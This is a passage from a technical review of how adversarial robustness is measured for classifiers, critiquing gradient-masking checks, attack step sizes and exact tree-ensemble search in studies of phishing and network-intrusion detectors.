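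The screening is least suitable for models without gradients. For a tree ensemble or a classifier that rounds its inputs, the average gradient length is zero, which counts as healthy. If the gradient stays at zero when noise is added, the noise signal doesn't trigger either. That leaves the gap as the only signal that can exceed its threshold, but the framework requires two. Talluri acknowledges that gradient length is less informative for non-differentiable components. For such models, an evaluator should treat a large gap alone as a warning.

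### Curves that pass every test

Such checks became a standard requirement for papers on randomised defences, according to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). Many authors took passing them as proof that their defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how strong to make it. Its original evaluation showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, which closely match the tests above.

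Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in its weights, using adversarial training in both cases. At ε = 4/255, they measured these accuracies:

| Attack | No noise | Noise, ordinary gradients | Noise, average of 25 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.7% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

PGD beats FGSM in every column, so comparing the two attacks does not reveal the masking. Under PGD with ordinary gradients, the noise seems to add nearly ten points of robust accuracy, but with averaged gradients the noisy network is six points worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal under PGD in all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type they tried. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that some masking may still go undetected.

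This kind of masking is hard to spot because it weakens the attacks without stopping them. The curve still falls to zero as ε grows, and the attacks still rank in the expected order, but the curve is too high throughout. If the same noise also weakens the black-box attacks, running them won't reveal the problem.

Carlini and colleagues therefore call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and put more weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The evaluator asks why the defence might stop existing attacks and removes that obstacle, for example by using BPDA against rounding or averaging gradients against noise. It helps to switch off parts of the defence first. If an attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack probably needs repair. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection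 it adds.

Running all five attacks in their standard form does not replace this work. The attacks were developed and tuned on other models, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation of a defence to be of very limited use without adaptive attacks. An ordinary classifier with no added defence requires less adaptation, but the attack should still account for preprocessing, such as a traffic detector clipping or rounding its features.

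A failed test doesn't prove that a model has no robustness. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows severe gradient masking under L2 attacks, but it kept about 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3 against the strongest attacks of the time in L∞, the norm it was trained for. The failure shows that the L2 curve from PGD is wrong, but measuring the error requires a better attack.

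## Experiments on tabular security classifiers

Studies of tabular data share some faults with the audited image defences, including badly chosen step sizes and attacks that can't use the model's output. The main example is the July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarey, which ran FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on security classifiers.

### Four datasets and three kinds of model

The first dataset describes legitimate and phishing web pages, and the other three describe network traffic:

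| Dataset | Content | Rows used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | URLs and page structure | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network connections | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Traffic of internet-connected devices | 40,000 | 10 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Encrypted web traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

Rajhans and Khawarey trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset. They also trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data. They had no graphics processor for this study, so training the network on the other two datasets would have taken too long.

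The experiments used FGSM and PGD only on the neural network. On the tree ensembles, they used Square Attack with 150 queries, HopSkipJump with 8 iterations of 20 probes, and ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates a gradient from the model's scores. ZOO used 20(d + 1) queries at each perturbation budget for d features, or 980 on the phishing data. The largest perturbation budget was 0.30 standard deviations per feature.

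The researchers therefore tested no model with both gradient and black-box attacks. They argue that hiding a network's gradients from the attacker would be an artificial restriction. That is reasonable as a threat model, but running black-box attacks on the networks would have provided a useful check on PGD, which turned out weaker than FGSM.

### The curve areas

The study summarises each curve by its Robustness Index, the area under the curve divided by 0.30. These are the results for the tree ensembles:

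| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
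| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Multiplying an index by 0.30 gives the average distance at which the attack succeeded, with failures counted as 0.30. For XGBoost on phishing, this distance is 0.29 standard deviations under ZOO, 0.20 under HopSkipJump and 0.11 under Square Attack. The model is the same, so the distances are larger under ZOO and HopSkipJump only because those attacks missed closer adversarial examples.

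Square Attack was the strongest attack on all eight models. HopSkipJump beat ZOO on seven of them, but not on the UNSW-NB15 random forest. That model was the most fragile in the study, with accuracy near zero at budgets above 0.167.

On phishing, the neural network had a clean accuracy of 0.857 and areas of 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. On UNSW-NB15, its clean accuracy was 0.774 and its areas were 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD. These areas can't be used to rank the network against the trees, because the trees were tested with different attacks.

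Rajhans and Khawarey interpret areas below 0.5 on HIKARI-2021 as near-random classification and call this the most extreme collapse of the four datasets, but both models have lower areas on UNSW-NB15. The comparison with random guessing is also misleading, because half of the HIKARI-2021 flows are harmless. An accuracy of 50% could mean that half of the flows in each class were misclassified, or that every malicious flow evaded detection while every harmless flow was still classified correctly. The second case would be far worse for a defender. Zaro avoids this ambiguity by counting only malicious flows.

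### Why ZOO fails on XGBoost

ZOO raises one feature at a time by a small amount h and measures how the loss responds. For feature j, with eⱼ as the vector that is 1 at feature j and 0 elsewhere, the estimated gradient is

ĝⱼ = (L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x)) / h

The attack then moves each feature according to the sign of its estimate. In the earlier example, a tree splits at 0.50 and the input is at 0.52. With h = 0.001, ZOO compares the scores at 0.520 and 0.521. Both are on the same side of the split, so the estimate is zero, like the true gradient. The same happens with XGBoost, which sums many trees.

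Rajhans and Khawarey describe the resulting updates as effectively random noise. The SHAP explanations of XGBoost's predictions, which assign each feature a share of the prediction, changed considerably, so ZOO did move the inputs. But these movements had no consistent harmful direction, so nearly all the phishing labels stayed the same.

A lack of queries doesn't explain ZOO's failure, since at each budget it had more than six times as many queries as Square Attack on the phishing data. XGBoost's area on phishing stayed at 0.970 as the share of features ZOO tested rose from 12% to 100%. In a separate test, it stayed at 0.920 as the number of steps rose from 20 to 200. On UNSW-NB15, testing more features lowered the area from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

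They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to a piecewise-constant model. Neither test varied h, so it would be more accurate to attribute the failure to the combination of such a model and a small h. If h were large enough to cross the nearest splits, many of the differences would be nonzero. At h = ε, ZOO would test almost the same inputs as the first steps of coordinate SimBA.

A random forest is piecewise constant too, but ZOO did better against it on every dataset. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging, which makes the forest's boundary smoother. Tree depth may also matter. On phishing and UNSW-NB15, the forest's trees could be 12 levels deep and XGBoost's only 6, so a tree could have up to 4,095 splits in the forest and 63 in XGBoost. With more splits, even a small h is more likely to cross one.

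The study also suggests that ZOO works better on forests with few features, because its area was only 0.679 on the 10 features of NF-ToN-IoT. But the area was lower, 0.654, on the 83 features of HIKARI-2021.

The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is the study's best-supported result. Over five random seeds, it averaged between 0.534 and 0.575 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The individual areas in the table above come from single runs.

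### HopSkipJump and the number of features

HopSkipJump doesn't depend on small differences in the score, but it was also weaker than Square Attack. The size of its disadvantage varied widely. In the table below, the cosine measures how well one direction estimate from 20 probes should match the true direction, assuming a locally flat boundary:

| Features | Dataset | Expected cosine | Gap, random forest | Gap, XGBoost |
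|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | NF-ToN-IoT | 0.77 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| 43 | UNSW-NB15 | 0.48 | 0.660 | 0.507 |
| 48 | Phishing | 0.46 | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| 83 | HIKARI-2021 | 0.37 | 0.127 | 0.456 |

Rajhans and Khawarey see a trend towards larger gaps with more features and suggest that high dimension hinders boundary search more than random search. The falling cosines make this plausible, but the gaps don't follow the number of features closely. A model with 48 features has the smallest gap in the table. They describe XGBoost's gap of 0.456 on HIKARI-2021 as the largest of the four datasets, but the gap on UNSW-NB15 is 0.507. The datasets also differ in their types of features and in the size of the trained trees, so comparing these four can't isolate the effect of dimension.

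Query limits could explain much of the gap, even though HopSkipJump had more queries per run. Its eight iterations take at least 284 queries on the phishing data, compared with Square Attack's 150 at each perturbation budget. But HopSkipJump uses only labels, which carry much less information than the scores Square Attack uses. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump needed very roughly 6 to 30 times as many queries as Square Attack to break half of the images. Eight iterations are therefore probably too few for dozens of features, and the researchers call the attack query-constrained.

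The experiments included longer runs of ZOO but not of HopSkipJump, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if HopSkipJump also ran longer. Running it for 50 iterations with 100 initial probes on the same inputs would test this. Equal sample sizes would also help, because HopSkipJump attacked only 120 inputs and Square Attack 300. With samples this small, the gaps of 0.012 to 0.056 could be due to chance, but those of 0.29 or more could not.

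### Retraining on Square Attack's examples

Rajhans and Khawarey also tried to harden the trees. They ran Square Attack on training inputs at ε = 0.30, added altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set, and trained the models again. These are the areas under Square Attack:

| Dataset | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
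| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 gained 0.075. The "before" figures for phishing differ from those in the main results by 0.01 and 0.02, a rough indication of how much results can vary between runs.

XGBoost's area under the robustness curve on phishing doubled, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. The position of its splits may explain this. Many of the phishing features have only two or three possible values, and the training data don't determine where between two values a tree should split. For a feature with values 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a budget of 0.30 standard deviations lets the attacker lower the value from 1 to 0.85. This crosses a split at 0.9 but not one at 0.5, although both splits classify real pages identically.

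Retraining adds rows with values such as 0.15 and 0.85, which would push splits towards the middle. This would make the model much more robust in feature space without affecting its accuracy on real pages. If this is right, much of XGBoost's original weakness involved values that no web page can have. Comparing the split positions before and after retraining would test this explanation.

The area of 0.755 was also measured with the attack that produced the training examples. Before retraining, HopSkipJump's area on this model was already lower, at 0.653. Unless retraining raised it by at least 0.10, HopSkipJump would now be the stronger attack, and its area should be the headline figure. Some evidence suggests that the hardening carries over to other attacks. For XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, the area rose by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump.

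### Why PGD looked weaker than FGSM

PGD's poor result first appeared in the researchers' February 2026 paper. There, Rajhans and Khawarey measured a clean accuracy of about 0.91 for their phishing network. At ε = 0.30, accuracy fell to 0.30 under FGSM but only to about 0.72 under PGD, which used ten steps of 0.01. Reviewers questioned this, so the July study tested five step sizes, always with ten steps. On UNSW-NB15, where FGSM's area was 0.713, PGD gave these results:

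| Step size | Furthest PGD can move a feature | PGD's area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05. The reach bound predicts this, because ten steps can cover the full budget of 0.30 only if each is at least 0.03.

Rajhans and Khawarey explain the result differently, but PGD's step size and clipping imply the opposite of their account. They argue that at a small budget such as 0.033, the projection keeps clipping PGD's steps, so the attack never reaches the edge of the allowed box, while at ε = 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 add up to the budget and PGD recovers FGSM's strength. However, ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, and clipping puts a feature exactly on the edge, which at ε = 0.033 takes four steps in the same direction. PGD should therefore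 keep up with FGSM at small budgets and fall behind above 0.10.

The February results can be used to check which version is right. Suppose both curves fall linearly from 0.91 at ε = 0 to 0.72 at ε = 0.10, after which PGD's stays flat and FGSM's falls linearly to 0.30 at ε = 0.30. The areas would then be 0.75 for PGD and 0.61 for FGSM, close to the 0.756 and 0.615 that Rajhans and Khawarey reported. The gap of 42 percentage points at ε = 0.30 also contradicts the idea that PGD recovers there.

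The July paper also describes the step size of 0.01 as the maximum budget divided by the number of steps, but that would be 0.03. It calls 0.01 the weakest setting tested, although 0.005 was weaker. It presents the problem as specific to tabular data in z-scores, but images would have the same problem if the steps were too short for the budget. Its advice to scale the step size with ε is still a clear improvement.

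In the February paper, the UNSW-NB15 network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 after adversarial training with FGSM examples, but the areas under its robustness curves were 0.78 for FGSM and 0.92 for PGD. A valid robustness curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, so its average height can't exceed 0.73. The attacks must have made many inputs easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in their FGSM-trained image network, which had no robustness against PGD. The higher areas are therefore not evidence that the training worked.

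The same sign appears in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending. On seven of eight performance measures, a model trained on PGD examples scored higher under PGD than on clean data. For the model trained on clean data, FGSM and PGD gave the same scores to three decimals on all eight measures. This may be because the loss is almost linear within the perturbation budget, but the match doesn't show that either attack found the worst case.

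### PGD with enough reach

PGD can clearly beat FGSM on traffic data if its steps are long enough. Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), used ART to attack a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15 traffic, with 24 timing features and 25 volume features. They scaled the features using the range of the training data and gave PGD 30 steps of ε/30, so its reach always equalled the budget. At ε = 0.1, these shares of 4,788 detected denial-of-service flows evaded the detector:

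| Features the attacker may change | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Volume only | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| Both | 60.8% | 80.9% |

An attacker who may change both volume and timing features can always leave timing alone, so the true success rate with both groups must be at least as high as with volume only. FGSM's rate was nearly 12 points lower with both groups, probably because it moves every available feature by the same amount, including timing features whose gradients point in the wrong direction for a full step. Its success with both groups also fell when ε rose above 0.05. PGD lost only half a point when timing features became available, so it corrected most of these mistakes.

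### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench (He et al.) covers more datasets, eleven in all, from areas such as finance, energy and healthcare, but none concern security. Its four models are logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers. The five attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD, and the L2 attacks DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner. Numerical features lie between 0 and 1, and the budgets go up to 1.

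The three L∞ attacks usually succeeded at smaller budgets than the L2 attacks. FGSM often did as well as BIM and PGD, but PGD was the best attack on the two transformers trained on breast cancer data.

Some of the curves on one of the transformers were clearly wrong at large budgets. BIM's success rate on a particle-physics dataset fell from 100% to about 40%, and on the breast cancer data it fell from about 35% to nearly zero at the largest budget, 1. An ideal attack would always succeed at that budget, because it covers the whole range of every feature. He and colleagues traced the problem to BIM's steps, which were too long here, though they had been too short in the phishing experiment. When they shortened the steps from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled their number to 20, the success rate stayed high.

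### How plausible the altered rows are

TabAttackBench also measures how unusual the altered rows look, in part by counting the share that are outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features normally vary together. A row can therefore be an outlier even if each of its values is common, for example if it combines a very large number of packets with very few bytes.

On census income data, FGSM, BIM and PGD turned nearly every row into an outlier, while DeepFool did so for 20% to 46% of rows, depending on the model. On the particle-physics dataset Higgs, the L∞ attacks produced 100% outliers in most cases, although their changes had an average L2 length of only 0.19 to 0.25. FGSM produced more outliers than DeepFool on the census data partly because it uses the whole perturbation budget on every row, even when a smaller change would be enough, while DeepFool stops just past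 the decision boundary. A binary search back towards the original row would make the comparison fairer.

He and colleagues also conclude that PGD moves rows unusually far. On one transformer trained on the breast cancer data, PGD's changes had an average L2 length of 2.11, compared with 0.34 for BIM. PGD's average exceeds what the benchmark's standard budget of 0.3 for these measurements allows, since the maximum length with 30 features is 0.3 × √30 = 1.64. Both averages do fit the budgets that He and colleagues list as best for this model, 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM. The gap therefore probably reflects the tenfold difference in budget more than a difference between the algorithms.

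The benchmark encodes categorical features such as occupation as one column per category, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others. On neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed almost none of these columns, while PGD changed about half. He et al. credit PGD's projection, but BIM uses the same one, so PGD's random start is a more likely cause. It moves about half of the zeros up and half down, and clipping to the valid range restores those that moved down. If the gradient in these columns is zero, later steps leave the raised values unchanged. The altered row then has small positive values for several extra occupations, which no real person's record could have.

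For network traffic, Espindola and colleagues tested directly for contradictions by checking eight relationships, such as whether two fields that record the same number of bytes agree, and whether the mean packet length lies between the minimum and the maximum. Every original record passed. Of the 3,871 flows that evaded detection when PGD could change both groups of features, 3,865 broke at least one relationship. When FGSM changed only timing features, 58 of the 2,942 flows that evaded detection broke one.

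Rajhans and Khawarey applied no such constraints and acknowledge that their attacks may produce records that no real flow could generate. In UNSW-NB15, they also replaced the names of protocols, services and connection states with integer codes, so an attack can give a flow a value between two protocols' codes. The missing constraints make their attacker stronger than a real one, while short searches, such as Square Attack's 150 queries, make it weaker. These errors shift the curves in opposite directions, so the areas under them don't give a reliable upper or lower bound on the detectors' robustness to real attackers.

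## Exact search and the limits set by real traffic and files

Zaro's study of intrusion detectors reduces both errors. It lets the attacker change only features that a sender can influence. For tree ensembles, it adds a search that either finds an evasion within the budget or proves that none exists. Under these conditions, the tree ensembles remained almost fully robust, although Square Attack had been highly effective against such models in Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments.

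### Four detectors on corrected traffic

Zaro uses a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of five days of labelled network traffic. Earlier audits had found systematic errors in how the original flows were built and labelled. Zaro also removes 384,746 exact duplicates, which could otherwise end up in both the training and the test data, and 28 flows whose features occur under two different labels. About 1.7 million flows remain.

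Each test set contains 14,642 attack flows from six families: 5,000 denial-of-service flows from one machine (DoS), 5,000 from many machines (DDoS), 2,309 port scans, 2,080 password-guessing flows, 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks. The detectors are a random forest with 100 trees, an XGBoost model with 300 trees, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small transformer for tabular data (FT-Transformer). Zaro repeats everything with five random seeds and sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless validation flows.

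All four detectors catch at least 99.9% of unaltered attack flows. Zaro treats this as an upper bound, because a random split puts near-identical flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. When the detectors were trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the latest 30%, the 1D-CNN's detection rate fell to 96.2%, and its lowest rate under attack at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 90.9% to 80.3%. The two tree ensembles lost less than two percentage points on either measure.

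The attacker can move 42 of the 82 features. After each perturbation, the code clips values to the range seen in training, rounds whole-number features and reorders each minimum, mean and maximum. These are the average detection rates:

| Attack | ε | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
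| FGSM, transferred | 0.2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 97.3% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

FGSM and PGD examples from the substitute network did no more damage to the tree ensembles than perturbations with random signs. The flat curves are therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the substitute's gradients may have pointed in useless directions. The same examples clearly affected the 1D-CNN at ε = 0.5 but were far weaker than white-box PGD.

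### Why SimBA did more damage than white-box PGD

An attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one with only scores, so SimBA's lead over PGD needs an explanation. At ε = 0.5 the lead could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both networks and are about ±16 points for the FT-Transformer. The evidence for a real gap is stronger at ε = 0.2 on the 1D-CNN, with 97.0 ± 2.1% under PGD and 90.9 ± 2.9% under SimBA.

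PGD and SimBA also attacked different samples. PGD ran on all 14,642 flows and SimBA on 2,253, exactly the number that a cap of 500 flows per family would give. DoS and DDoS flows make up 68% of PGD's sample and 44% of SimBA's, while botnet and web attacks make up 2% of PGD's and 11% of SimBA's. According to Zaro, the neural detectors are least robust on botnet and web attacks.

This difference in samples could account for the FT-Transformer's entire gap at ε = 0.5. If PGD broke no DoS or DDoS flows, all the botnet and web flows, and 53% of the rest, detection would be 82.4% on PGD's sample and about 65% on SimBA's, slightly below the 66.7% that Zaro measured for SimBA. The real breakdown is probably less extreme, but without it, the detection rates for PGD and SimBA aren't directly comparable.

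PGD's settings may have weakened it too. It took ten steps, while SimBA's two passes over 42 features allow up to 168 queries per flow. Zaro doesn't give PGD's step size, so it's unclear whether the attack could cross the whole box.

Rounding can also hurt small steps more than large ones. For a packet count of 1 and a feature with the median spread, a PGD step of 0.05 multiplies 1 + x by about 1.17, which raises the count to 1.35. If the code rounds after every step, the count returns to 1 each time. A single SimBA step of 0.5 raises it to 9. SimBA also benefits if it scores the rounded flow, because it then keeps only changes that remain after rounding, while PGD's gradient doesn't account for rounding.

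Running PGD on SimBA's 2,253 flows would show how much of the gap comes from the sample. If a gap remained, the next run should use 100 steps, several random starts and rounding only at the end. Until then, the SimBA figures are the better estimate for these networks, though both the SimBA and PGD figures may be too high.

### Checking every point in the box

On tree models, SimBA can skip over feature values that would reduce detection. Zaro's tree-aware search also tests values around the splits, but at ε = 0.5 it lowered detection only to 99.3% for the random forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. The search still changes one feature at a time, so it could miss an evasion that requires changing two features together.

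Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to rule this out. A tree ensemble's output depends only on which side of each split the input falls, so there are finitely many cases. They express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each split, such as x₁ < 0.50, gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input satisfies it and 0 if not.
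2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input ends there. Exactly one leaf per tree must be 1.
3. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, a value below 0.30 is also below 0.50, and a leaf can be 1 only if every split on its path agrees.
4. A further constraint requires the values of the active leaves to add up to a different label.
5. The solver minimises the distance from the original input. For each feature, the cheapest value in an interval between splits is the edge nearest the original.

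Suppose a detector flags an input if its score is positive, and the score depends on two features:

| | x₂ ≥ 0.30 | x₂ < 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ < 0.50 | 3 | −1 |

The input (0.52, 0.35) has a score of 1. Changing either feature alone raises the score, so a search that changes one feature at a time stays at the original input. The solver finds that crossing both splits lowers the score to −1, at an L∞ distance just above 0.05. With a budget of 0.04, x₂ can't cross its split and the program has no solution. As *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out, this proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget, which a failed run of any of the five attacks can't do.

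Exact search can take a lot of computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, by turning a logical formula into an ensemble. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total is positive only if every clause is true. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. The solver could handle ordinary trained ensembles, but it was still running after a day on one hardened model.

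Zaro adds the attacker's restrictions to the program: 40 features stay fixed, the other 42 stay within ε, whole numbers stay whole, and minimums, means and maximums stay in order. The solver then looks for any point in this box with a score below the detection threshold. Zaro ran it on up to 200 flows per family and seed:

| | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at ε = 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
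| Detection at ε = 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The ranges reflect 49 searches that ended without a clear answer. Another 55 found an evasion that worked on the real model. For the sampled flows, the ideal robustness curve is therefore known to within half a percentage point at these two budgets. It cannot be determined this precisely from curves measured with FGSM, PGD, Square Attack, SimBA or HopSkipJump.

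At ε = 0.2, XGBoost's detection rate was 99.7% under the tree-aware search but 100.0% under the exact search. A heuristic can't find evasions that the exact search has ruled out for the same flows under the same rules, so either the samples or the rules must have differed slightly. The difference is about three flows per seed and doesn't affect the main result.

### Two opposite results on tree ensembles

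Earlier results explain why Zaro had not expected the trees to hold up so well. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and found that boosted trees and random forests could be evaded with the smallest changes under every norm they tried. The comparison with neural networks was unfair to the trees, because the solver found the exact minimum change for the trees, while the heuristic attacks on the networks may have missed smaller changes. But linear models were also harder to evade than the trees, and the solver was exact for them too.

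The clash with Rajhans and Khawarey is sharper, since both studies attack random forests and XGBoost on network traffic. Square Attack drove their UNSW-NB15 forest's accuracy almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. The strength of the attacks can't explain the difference. Zaro's exact search covers every point that Square Attack could test in the same box, and Square Attack had only 150 queries. The explanation must lie in the models, the data or the rules:

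| | Zaro | Rajhans and Khawarey |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker can move | 42 of 82 | All, from 10 to 83 |
| Inputs attacked | Malicious flows only | Both classes |
| Measure | Detection at 1% false alarms | Accuracy |
| One unit of ε | Standard deviation after taking logarithms | Standard deviation of raw values |
| Rules on altered values | Range, whole numbers, order of min, mean and max | None |
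| Data | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Three other traffic datasets and phishing pages |
| Inputs per run | About 1,000 for the exact search, 2,253 for SimBA | 300 for Square Attack |

**Movable features.** Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use the 40 fixed features, such as the victim's replies and TCP flags (markers in packet headers), but hasn't checked this. If enough trees rely on these fixed features, no change to the other 42 can bring the score below the threshold. The results on handwritten digits fit this explanation, since the attacker could change every pixel.

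Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, ran an exact search over 30 phishing-detection features, each with a value of −1 (suspicious), 0 or 1 (legitimate). The attacker may only move features towards 1. Moving a surface feature, such as a detail of the page's links, has a cost of 1 per level, while moving a feature such as the domain's age has a cost of 4.

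The median evasion cost was 2 for all four models, from logistic regression to XGBoost. For each model, between 82% and 96% of the edits were to its three most-edited features. The easy edits available therefore mattered more than the type of model. Preventing changes to some features helps only if it blocks every easy, influential edit. With a small set of features that were mostly hard to change, the median stayed at 2 because one feature was still easy to change.

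The two values of ε allow very different changes. Suppose 99% of flows carry 500 bytes and 1% carry a million. The standard deviation of the raw values is about 99,000 bytes, so an ε of 0.3 lets an attacker raise a 500-byte flow to about 30,000 bytes. After taking logarithms, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker raise it to only about 730 bytes. Traffic features often have such long tails, so budgets in raw standard deviations can let small flows cross many more splits.

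When accuracy is measured, a flow normally counts as malicious if its score exceeds 0.5. The threshold that gives 1% false alarms can be far lower if the detector gives nearly all harmless flows a score close to zero. An attacker then has to change the votes of almost all the trees instead of half. In Zaro's multi-class versions of the tree models, the threshold was low enough to flag every flow that the model assigned to an attack class.

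Attacking both classes may also matter. Accuracy under Square Attack ended near 50% on the balanced NF-ToN-IoT data, but if all the errors were false alarms, Zaro's measure would show no loss. This can't explain the UNSW-NB15 forest's result, because an accuracy near zero means that malicious flows evaded it too.

Some datasets may separate the classes by wider margins than others, and neither study tested the other's data. Sample size is the least likely explanation, because the margin of error with 300 inputs is about 6 points at most, far too small to explain the gap between near-perfect detection and near-zero accuracy.

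The most informative experiment would rerun the exact search on Zaro's trees with all 82 features movable and everything else unchanged. If detection fell sharply, the fixed features would be the main reason for the trees' robustness. If it stayed near 99%, the next runs should use a threshold of 0.5 and then raw units, changing one setting at a time. The reverse test would attack the UNSW-NB15 forest with only sender-controlled features movable and report the two classes separately. Until someone runs these tests, neither study supports a general conclusion about tree ensembles.

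### Flows that contradict themselves

Limiting which features an attack can change doesn't guarantee that the altered flow could exist. CICFlowMeter, the program that computes the features, derives some of them from others; for example, bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such identities, all of which hold for every unaltered test flow. After an attack, the identities that involved a changed feature failed for 74% to 93% of flows, averaged over the identities. This average was already 74% to 81% at ε = 0.05.

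Zaro then repeated the attacks with all eight identities recomputed after every step:

| SimBA at ε = 0.5 | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection without repair | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Detection with repair | 99.7% | 99.4% | 20.7% | 65.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so SimBA didn't depend on the contradictions. The effect was larger for the 1D-CNN at budgets up to 0.2, where the lowest detection rate under any attack rose from 90.9% to 94.3%.

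Repair doesn't always make an attack weaker. If the attacker increases the bytes and shortens the duration, the recomputed rate changes by more than either of them, so the repaired flow is more realistic but may lie outside the original ε-box. Satisfying eight identities doesn't make a flow real either, as Zaro acknowledges. Some packet sequence would still have to produce all 82 values at once.

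### Robustness did not predict detection of new attacks

The study began with a different aim. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for "zero-day" attacks, meaning attacks that a detector has never seen, and added real unseen families only as a sanity check. For this check, Zaro retrained each detector without one family and then tested it on that family:

| Detector | Lowest detection under attack, ε ≤ 0.2 | Average detection of unseen families |
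|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The gaps range from 24 to 72 points. The two tree ensembles rank above the two networks in both robustness and detection of unseen families, but the two rankings otherwise differ. XGBoost is as robust as the random forest but detects about half as much new traffic. With only four models, the rank correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

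This is plausible because ε keeps an altered flow close to a type of attack the detector was trained on, while a new family can lie anywhere in feature space. Results for new families also varied greatly between seeds. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

The gap persisted when Zaro weighted all families equally on both sides. It also appeared on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where it ranged from 17 to 68 points across three detectors. A high robustness curve is therefore not evidence that a detector will catch new kinds of attack.

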